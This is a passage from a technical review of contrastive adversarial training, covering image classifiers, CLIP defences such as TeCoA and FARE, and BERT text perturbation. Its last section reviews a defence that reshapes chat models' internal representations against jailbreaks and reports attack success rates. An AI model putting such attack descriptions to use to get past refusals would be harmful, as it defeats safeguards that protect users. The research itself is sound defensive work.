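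In Park and colleagues' tests, the baselines' accuracies under PGD are typical, but several drop unusually far from there under AutoAttack. Adversarial training and TRADES lose 11 points, compared with 2 to 6 in the other groups' tests, and AdvCL loses 13 instead of 3. AFA and AWP, its closest competitor in the paper, lose only 5 to 6 points. Either the other baseline networks are unusual, or AutoAttack did not run under the same conditions for every network. Finding out would require rerunning AutoAttack on the trained networks.

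The training recipe also favoured AFA. Park and colleagues trained their adversarial baselines for 76 passes through the data. AFA's encoder trained for 400 passes with two attacked views of each image per pass, which makes 800 attacked views per training image, against 76 for adversarial training. Bui and colleagues trained their baseline for 200 passes, with settings from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang and colleagues, 2020). They apparently also used a weight decay five times as large as Park and colleagues did (their paper lists the value as momentum, which must be a mistake).

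Park and colleagues' baselines also look weak on a much larger network, a WideResNet-36-10. Moving to it lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.18% to 47.58% for adversarial training and raised it by only 0.3 points for TRADES. Larger networks normally help, and Bui and colleagues gained about two points under both PGD and AutoAttack by moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-34-10. Park and colleagues' training recipe therefore probably didn't suit their baselines.

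AFA is no more robust than the best ResNet-18 networks. Zhou and colleagues list two entries by Addepalli and colleagues from the public leaderboard. Both were trained without extra data, and neither has contrastive clustering as its stated aim. The better one reaches 52.48% under AutoAttack, 0.4 points more than AFA, with 85.71% on clean images. AFA still leads in clean accuracy by 5.3 points, at 91.01%. That would be a very good result, matching what Park and colleagues got from a much larger WideResNet-28-10 with a million extra images, so it is the result that most needs an independent rerun.

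Bui and colleagues claim a smaller gain, 1.5 points under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, but over a better baseline. They don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so we can't tell how much of the gain could be luck. Zhou and colleagues found variation of up to 1.3 points in their own experiments, so a 1.5-point gain from what appears to be a single run is encouraging but not conclusive. Bui and colleagues' larger WideResNet was less robust than all four leaderboard entries they compared it with. One of those entries, by Cui and colleagues, was also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 88.22% against 87.70%.

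The choice of checkpoint can also create a gain. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training while their clean accuracy still improves. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, MOREL's final network beat MART's by 4.7 points under 100 steps of PGD. At the best checkpoints the lead was 0.1 points, 56.46% against 56.36%. MOREL may well reduce late overfitting, but saving the best checkpoint gives nearly the same robustness with MART alone.

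MOREL was also trained with batches of eight images while the baselines kept their original configurations, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In Hotegni and Peitz's own tests, MOREL became less robust as the batch size grew from 8 to 512, so some of its small gain over the baselines may come from the small batches.

### Generated images and larger networks

The leaderboard's history shows how much robustness has come from other sources. In a RobustBench snapshot from around the end of 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 ranks first with 65.87% robust accuracy and 91.10% clean accuracy, followed by a WideResNet-28-10 with 62.76% and 89.48%. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a later, undated copy of the CIFAR-10 table, led by two 2023 papers with 71.07% and 70.69% robust accuracy. Both used 50 million synthetic images. These aren't the standings for late 2026, and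 newer entries may well score higher.

The 70.69% entry appears to be the full-scale version of the method by Wang and colleagues on which Park and colleagues tested joint AFA. Its loss is plain TRADES, with no contrastive term. The leaderboard lists architectures and extra data but not losses, so it doesn't show whether the 71.07% entry uses a contrastive term. The titles of entries around 58% to 60% mention weight perturbation, reweighted examples, unlabelled data, generated data and data filtering, but not contrastive learning, though a loss could include a contrastive term that the title doesn't mention. Nothing in these results suggests that supervised contrastive learning produced any of the leading networks.

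In Wang and colleagues' method, generated images make up 70% of every training batch, and a non-robust classifier labels them. They probably help because adversarial training overfits easily, and new images are harder to memorise than the same 50,000 photographs.

The effect of the generated images is clearly large, but its exact size is hard to isolate. In Park and colleagues' rerun, Wang and colleagues' recipe with one million generated images reached 63.07% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-28-10. The leaderboard's original TRADES entry, which uses a somewhat larger WideResNet-34-10 and no extra data, reached 53.08%. The ten-point gap also reflects longer training and averaging the weights over time, so it is an upper estimate of the images' effect.

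Small networks also benefit from synthetic images. *Initial Query* lists a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, that reached 58.50% robust accuracy with 100 million of them. (Zhou and colleagues credit these figures to a different paper.) The best ResNet-18 without extra data in their comparison reached 52.48%. The methods differ, so the six-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the images, but it is about twice AFA's lead over well-tuned adversarial training. AutoAttack alone gave 58.63% for the PreActResNet-18, but the leaderboard lists 58.50% because the network's designers also ran a further targeted attack. That attack lowered the figure by only 0.13 points, which is a good sign that AutoAttack is reliable for networks trained in the usual way.

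Network size also contributes. The two leading networks of 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters and a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million, differ by 3.1 points. If they were trained the same way, most of that gap comes from size. Size might likewise explain about three of the 7.6 points between Park and colleagues' rerun at 63.07% and the leaderboard's 70.69%. The other four or five would then come from fifty times as many images and longer training. This split is rough because nobody changed one factor at a time.

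The contrastive term hasn't yet added to the robustness that the rest of the training recipe provides. Joint AFA was no more robust than the same recipe without the term, and Park and colleagues left larger networks and more generated images to future work.

### The supervised methods side by side

The table collects the CIFAR-10 results for methods that use class labels in a contrastive term, though WSCAT gets most of its labels from a network's predictions. The rows are in rough order of publication and shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the training recipes, the attacks and even the amount of labelled data differ. Each baseline is an AutoAttack figure from the same paper as the method. "Missing" marks a value that no paper in the table gives in usable form.

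| Method | Network | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % | Baseline, % | Extra data | Repeated runs | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCL (Bui and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 85.02 | 50.31 | Adversarial training, 48.81 | None | Missing | Missing |
| ASCL (Bui and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.70 | 52.80 | Adversarial training, 51.12 | None | Missing | Missing |
| ASCL (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 81.67 | 45.70 | TRADES, 45.41 | None | Missing | Missing |
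| ANCRA with TRADES (Zhou and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | Missing | 51.99, adapted attack | TRADES, 50.79 | None | Number missing | Missing |
| AFA (Park and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 91.01 | 52.05 | TRADES, 40.03 | None | Missing | Missing |
| Joint AFA (Park and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79 | 62.94 | Wang and colleagues, 63.07 | 1 million generated images | Missing | Missing |
| MOREL with TRADES (Hotegni and Peitz) | ResNet-18 | 79.96 | Missing | Missing | None | Missing | Missing |
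| WSCAT (Zhang, Wu and Yang) | WideResNet-28-10 | 80.93 | 52.23 | RST, 42.94 | 46,000 of the 50,000 images unlabelled | Three data splits | Missing |
| ANCHOR (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 81.40 | 46.07 | Li and colleagues, 45.70, copied | None | Missing | Missing |

The listed differences range from −0.13 to +1.7 points, excluding AFA on a ResNet-18, whose baselines look too low, and WSCAT, whose baseline used poorer pseudo-labels. Zhou and colleagues report variation of about this size between their own results. WSCAT is the only method here with a stated number of repetitions. It still led its baseline by 5.1 points when both used the same type of pseudo-labels, which is the best evidence in the table that a contrastive term can help, at least when labels are scarce.

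The closest thing to a replication is discouraging but not very informative. Park and colleagues based one comparison run on Bui and colleagues' work, adding a SupCon loss to adversarial cross-entropy. The run reached 41.42% accuracy under PGD-20, almost eight points below their own adversarial training, whereas Bui and colleagues had found a small gain. But Park and colleagues computed the contrastive loss only on clean images, leaving out the adversarial positives that the original method depends on.

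## The same idea in image-text models and language models

The losses so far compare images with other images. In an image-text model, the class name can serve as the positive, so every image of a class has the same fixed target.

### Class names as targets

CLIP is an image-text model pre-trained on about 400 million images and their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder output vectors in the same space, and its contrastive loss trains them to place each image near its own caption. To sort pictures into cats and trucks, one gives the text encoder the sentences "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a truck" and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled pictures of those classes. It works like the nearest-centre classifier discussed earlier, with text embeddings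 as the class centres.

CLIP is as easy to attack as an ordinary classifier. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) as a defence. It fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. If $z'$ is the embedding of an attacked picture of class $y$, and $t_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$, the loss is

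$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z',t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z',t_k)/\tau)}.$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the loss without the temperature $\tau$. As written, the formula would cap the true class's probability at 0.7% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the code presumably scales the similarities.

TeCoA uses a contrastive loss in which each image has one positive, the text for its class, and $K-1$ negatives, the texts for the other classes. SupCon would instead use every other view of that class in the batch as a positive, whose embeddings would change during training. TeCoA's targets stay fixed, don't depend on the batch and include no false negatives. Images of the same class still move closer together, but only because they share a target.

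This is ordinary adversarial training with a final layer whose weights come from the text encoder. AFA's loss takes nearly the same form once the clean examples in each class have collapsed to a single point in feature space, with class centres in place of text embeddings.

Mao and colleagues report that their approach improved robustness by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs instead of the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning the encoder worked better than prompt tuning when the loss used text, but worse when it didn't.

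### Matching the original features

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA only controls an image's similarity to the ImageNet class texts. The encoder can distort features that matter for other classes, such as car models or flower species, without raising the loss. Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|f(x')-f_0(x)\|^2,$$

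where $f$ is the encoder in training and $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. FARE is pure pair agreement, with no class positives and no negatives.

Training only for agreement between pairs can lead to a constant output. Here, a constant output would have a high loss because the target comes from a frozen encoder that already separates classes. The loss also limits how far an attack can move the features. If the loss for a picture is $L$, the new encoder's outputs for the clean picture and every allowed perturbation lie within $\sqrt{L}$ of the same point, so an attack can move the features by at most $2\sqrt{L}$. In practice, PGD only estimates the maximum loss over these perturbations, so the bound isn't certain.

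Schlarmann and colleagues used each method to fine-tune a large CLIP encoder on ImageNet for two epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and the average over 13 other datasets. The budget after each method's name is the one used in training.

| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Other datasets: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
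| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On ImageNet, whose class names TeCoA was trained on, TeCoA is 8 to 21 points more robust than FARE, and the labels also raised its clean accuracy. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy, and which model is more robust depends on the training and attack budgets. FARE is 3.6 points ahead against attacks at 2/255 when both models were trained at 4/255, but 6.5 points behind against attacks at 4/255 when both were trained at 2/255. Class targets therefore seem to help most with the classes they name.

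FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes from one dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue images. FARE scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the two methods score almost the same, 30.9% and 31.0%.

These figures come from two of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR. The perturbation budgets are also much smaller than the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the robust accuracies aren't comparable with those of AFA or ASCL.

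FARE also has an advantage when CLIP is part of a larger system. LLaVA, a language model that can answer questions about pictures, gets its visual input from CLIP's image encoder and uses both the length and the direction of the feature vectors. TeCoA trains with cosine similarities, which don't depend on length, so the length can change during training, whereas FARE preserves it. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped the encoders without retraining LLaVA and averaged its scores over two captioning and two question-answering tasks. On unperturbed images, the average fell from 76.2 with the original encoder to 55.2 with TeCoA and 65.0 with FARE, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0 for the original encoder, 24.0 for TeCoA and 26.3 for FARE.

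### Learning from a robust teacher

Dong, Liu and colleagues, in *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, transfer robustness from a large CLIP model to a small one. Their paper's supplement specifies that the large model, the teacher, Dong and colleagues first made robust with TeCoA. For each picture, the method generates ten adversarial versions and trains the small model, the student, to match the teacher's class probabilities on the clean picture and on every version:

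$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big) + \frac{\beta}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x'_i)\,\|\,p_S(x'_i)\big).$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. Another term matches the overall distribution of their predictions across the ten versions. The student's loss penalizes disagreement between the two networks on the same input and uses no contrastive positives. Class texts affect the loss only through the way CLIP computes probabilities.

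Dong and colleagues compared the student with networks of the same size, averaging results over ImageNet and 14 other datasets at a perturbation budget of 2/255. PMG-AFT is a variant of TeCoA that adds two terms guided by the original CLIP, as *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) explains.

| Method | What an attacked image should match | Clean, % | PGD-20, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
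| TeCoA | Its class text | 48.83 | 27.33 | 25.75 |
| PMG-AFT | Its class text, with guidance from the original CLIP | 49.71 | 28.44 | 26.98 |
| FARE | The original CLIP's clean features | 56.68 | 30.94 | 29.30 |
| Dong and colleagues | The teacher's prediction for the same attacked image | 58.96 | 35.70 | 34.16 |

The distilled student does best in every column, but it is the only one that learned from a larger robust network. Matching the teacher on ordinary adversarial examples, without the new attack or the distribution term, already gave 31.06% under AutoAttack. The new attack raised this to 33.29%, and the distribution term produced the remaining gain.

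PCAM distorts this average too. Without it, the student's lead over FARE under PGD-20 falls from 4.8 points to 3.5. Dong and colleagues also chose their settings using part of CIFAR-10, one of the supposedly unseen test datasets, although that can't explain the gains on most of the other datasets.

The new attack is meant to produce ten versions that the student mistakes for different classes. It measures this variety by the average class number, weighted by the student's probabilities. But an even split between classes 1 and 999 gets the same value as certainty about class 500, and because class numbers are arbitrary, renumbering the classes would change which versions count as diverse. The ablation suggests that the attack helps anyway, perhaps because it also pushes both networks towards errors.

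### Captions and richer descriptions

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), Xing, Wang and colleagues argue that using class names as targets can damage CLIP's image encoder by pulling many different pictures towards one short prompt, much as class collapse can remove differences within a class. Their method, AdvFLYP, returns to CLIP's original contrastive task. It trains on one million web pictures, each with its own caption as the only positive and the other captions in the batch as negatives.

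This reintroduces false negatives, because two pictures of dogs count as negatives for each other even when their captions are nearly the same. The loss also compares each caption with every attacked picture in the batch, so PGD has to optimise all the perturbations together.

The full version of AdvFLYP also trains the model to keep the features and predictions of attacked pictures close to those of the clean pictures and of the original CLIP. Xing and colleagues found that matching features mainly helps clean accuracy, while matching predictions mainly helps robustness. They report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets. AdvFLYP changes the loss and also replaces ImageNet with web pictures, so that comparison alone doesn't show that captions make better positives than class names.

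*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) keeps classes but uses richer descriptions of them to generate the training attacks. It starts from the idea that an image altered to fool CLIP with one standard prompt may no longer fool it when more detailed text replaces the prompt. Training on such images makes the encoder less robust. The paper reports better robustness than earlier methods on 16 datasets. Using several descriptions partly returns to many positives per class, though these positives are sentences rather than other images.

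*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a 6.4% average gain in robustness over FARE under PGD-20, apparently at a budget of only 1/255. PGD seems less misleading here than for several CIFAR-10 methods, since all four methods in Dong and colleagues' table lose less than two points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Differing budgets still make comparison difficult. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) describes a light setting with two attack steps at 1/255, following TeCoA, and a stronger one with ten steps at 2/255, following FARE.

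### Perturbing text

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so text defences use one of two kinds of perturbation. The first replaces words or rephrases the sentence, which is realistic but may change the meaning. The second adds a small vector to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. Gradients can be used to choose this vector, as they are for changes to pixels, but the result may not correspond to any actual sentence.

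Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Contrastive Representation Adversarial Learning for NLP Tasks*, perturb the word embeddings of BERT, a widely used language encoder. Their method, supervised contrastive adversarial learning (SCAL), takes one gradient step of fixed length that raises the classification loss:

$$e' = e + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_e \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\|\nabla_e \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\|_2},$$

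where $e$ stands for the sentence's word embeddings. Training then minimises the average cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed versions, plus a contrastive term.

Despite the method's name, that contrastive term doesn't use labels, which enter only through the cross-entropy and the perturbation it produces. Each sentence has one positive, its own perturbed version, and the other sentences in the batch are negatives whatever their class. Six of the seven tasks that Miao and colleagues list from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, have only two classes. If those two classes are balanced, about half of the negatives would be false negatives, meaning that they belong to the same class as the sentence.

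SCAL beat plain BERT by more than 1.75% on the GLUE tasks. GLUE uses ordinary text, so this gain doesn't measure robustness, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the contrastive term from that of training on perturbed inputs. Miao and colleagues also claim the best results at the time on several adversarial test sets for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) changes actual words instead. An attack finds a reworded sentence that the encoder places far from the original, and the contrastive loss pulls the two together. This method also uses one positive per sentence and needs no labels.

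### Separating harmful from harmless requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get around the refusals. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by changing the model's internal representations, the vectors that its layers compute while processing text. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples, each a request with a response, and compare the copy's representations with those of the frozen original.

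Let $h$ be a representation in the original model and $h'$ the corresponding one in the new model. The subscripts $b$ and $h$ mark harmless (benign) and harmful examples, and $\bar h'$ is the mean of the new harmful representations in the batch. The method uses two triplet losses with margins $m_b$ and $m_h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{b} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_b, h_b) - d(h'_b, \bar h') + m_b\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{h} = \max\big(0,\; d(h'_h, \bar h') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big).$$

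$\mathcal{L}_b$ keeps each harmless representation near its value in the original model and away from the harmful mean. $\mathcal{L}_h$ pulls harmful representations towards their mean and away from their original values. Another term keeps the new model's output probabilities on harmless examples close to the original model's.

A harmless example has one positive, its own original representation, so this part of the method resembles FARE with a negative added. A harmful example's one positive is an average over all the harmful examples in the batch, which is closer to SupCon's many positives. This difference makes sense because harmless requests need different answers, while the same refusal can answer most harmful requests. Class collapse would therefore be a serious fault among harmless examples, but it is close to the aim among harmful ones.

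A version with adversarial training also inserts a small network between two of the model's layers and trains that network to make the model produce harmful responses. Simko and colleagues added this network because the original model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests, so the representations of those requests contain little information about how the model behaves when an attack succeeds.

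The table shows how well the defence worked on Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model. It gives the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. One attack changes the prompt's text and the other changes its embeddings directly. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are automatic methods for judging whether a response is harmful. Circuit breakers and RepBend are earlier defences that also alter representations.

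| Model | Text attack: HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Embedding attack: HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.50 | 40.00 | 100.00 | 90.24 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75 | 3.75 | 90.24 | 29.27 |
| RepBend | 11.25 | 6.25 | 73.17 | 39.02 |
| Triplet losses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.85 | 12.20 |
| Triplet losses + adversarial training | 3.75 | 2.50 | 75.61 | 4.88 |

Both versions beat the earlier defences against the text attack. Against the embedding attack, the result depends heavily on the judge. For the adversarially trained version, the attack succeeds on 31 of 41 requests according to HarmBench, but on only two according to StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues attribute such gaps to HarmBench's tendency to judge a response by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. This explanation is reasonable, but the true rate could lie anywhere between the two.

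The paper's introduction reports reductions from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for the text attack. Those figures come from different judges, and no single version of the model achieved both. The version with adversarial training reached 5%, and the version without it reached 0%. The tests were also small, with 41 requests for the embedding attack and 80 for the text attack, so the difference between 12.20% and 4.88% on the embedding attack is only three requests.

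The defence reduced general ability only slightly. With adversarial training, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.36% to 74.91%, whereas RepBend lowered it to 49.05%.

In the ablation, pulling harmful representations together consistently improved the defence. Adding the term that pushes harmless representations away from the harmful mean helped against text attacks, but leaving it out worked better against embedding attacks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from clustering the harmful examples and moving them away from their original positions, rather than from separating the two classes directly.

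These attacks have no fixed budget, so the results include no equivalent of robust accuracy at 8/255. Simko and colleagues used six settings for the embedding attack and counted the most harmful result for each request, but they acknowledge that more attempts could raise the success rate and that attacks on the representations might still work. Mistral 7B, the other model they tested, remained more vulnerable than Llama. The defence can also produce incoherent answers if the model treats a harmless request as harmful. Adversarial training took up to 12 hours on one graphics processor for Llama 3 8B, and Simko and colleagues warn that the computation required may limit its use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.
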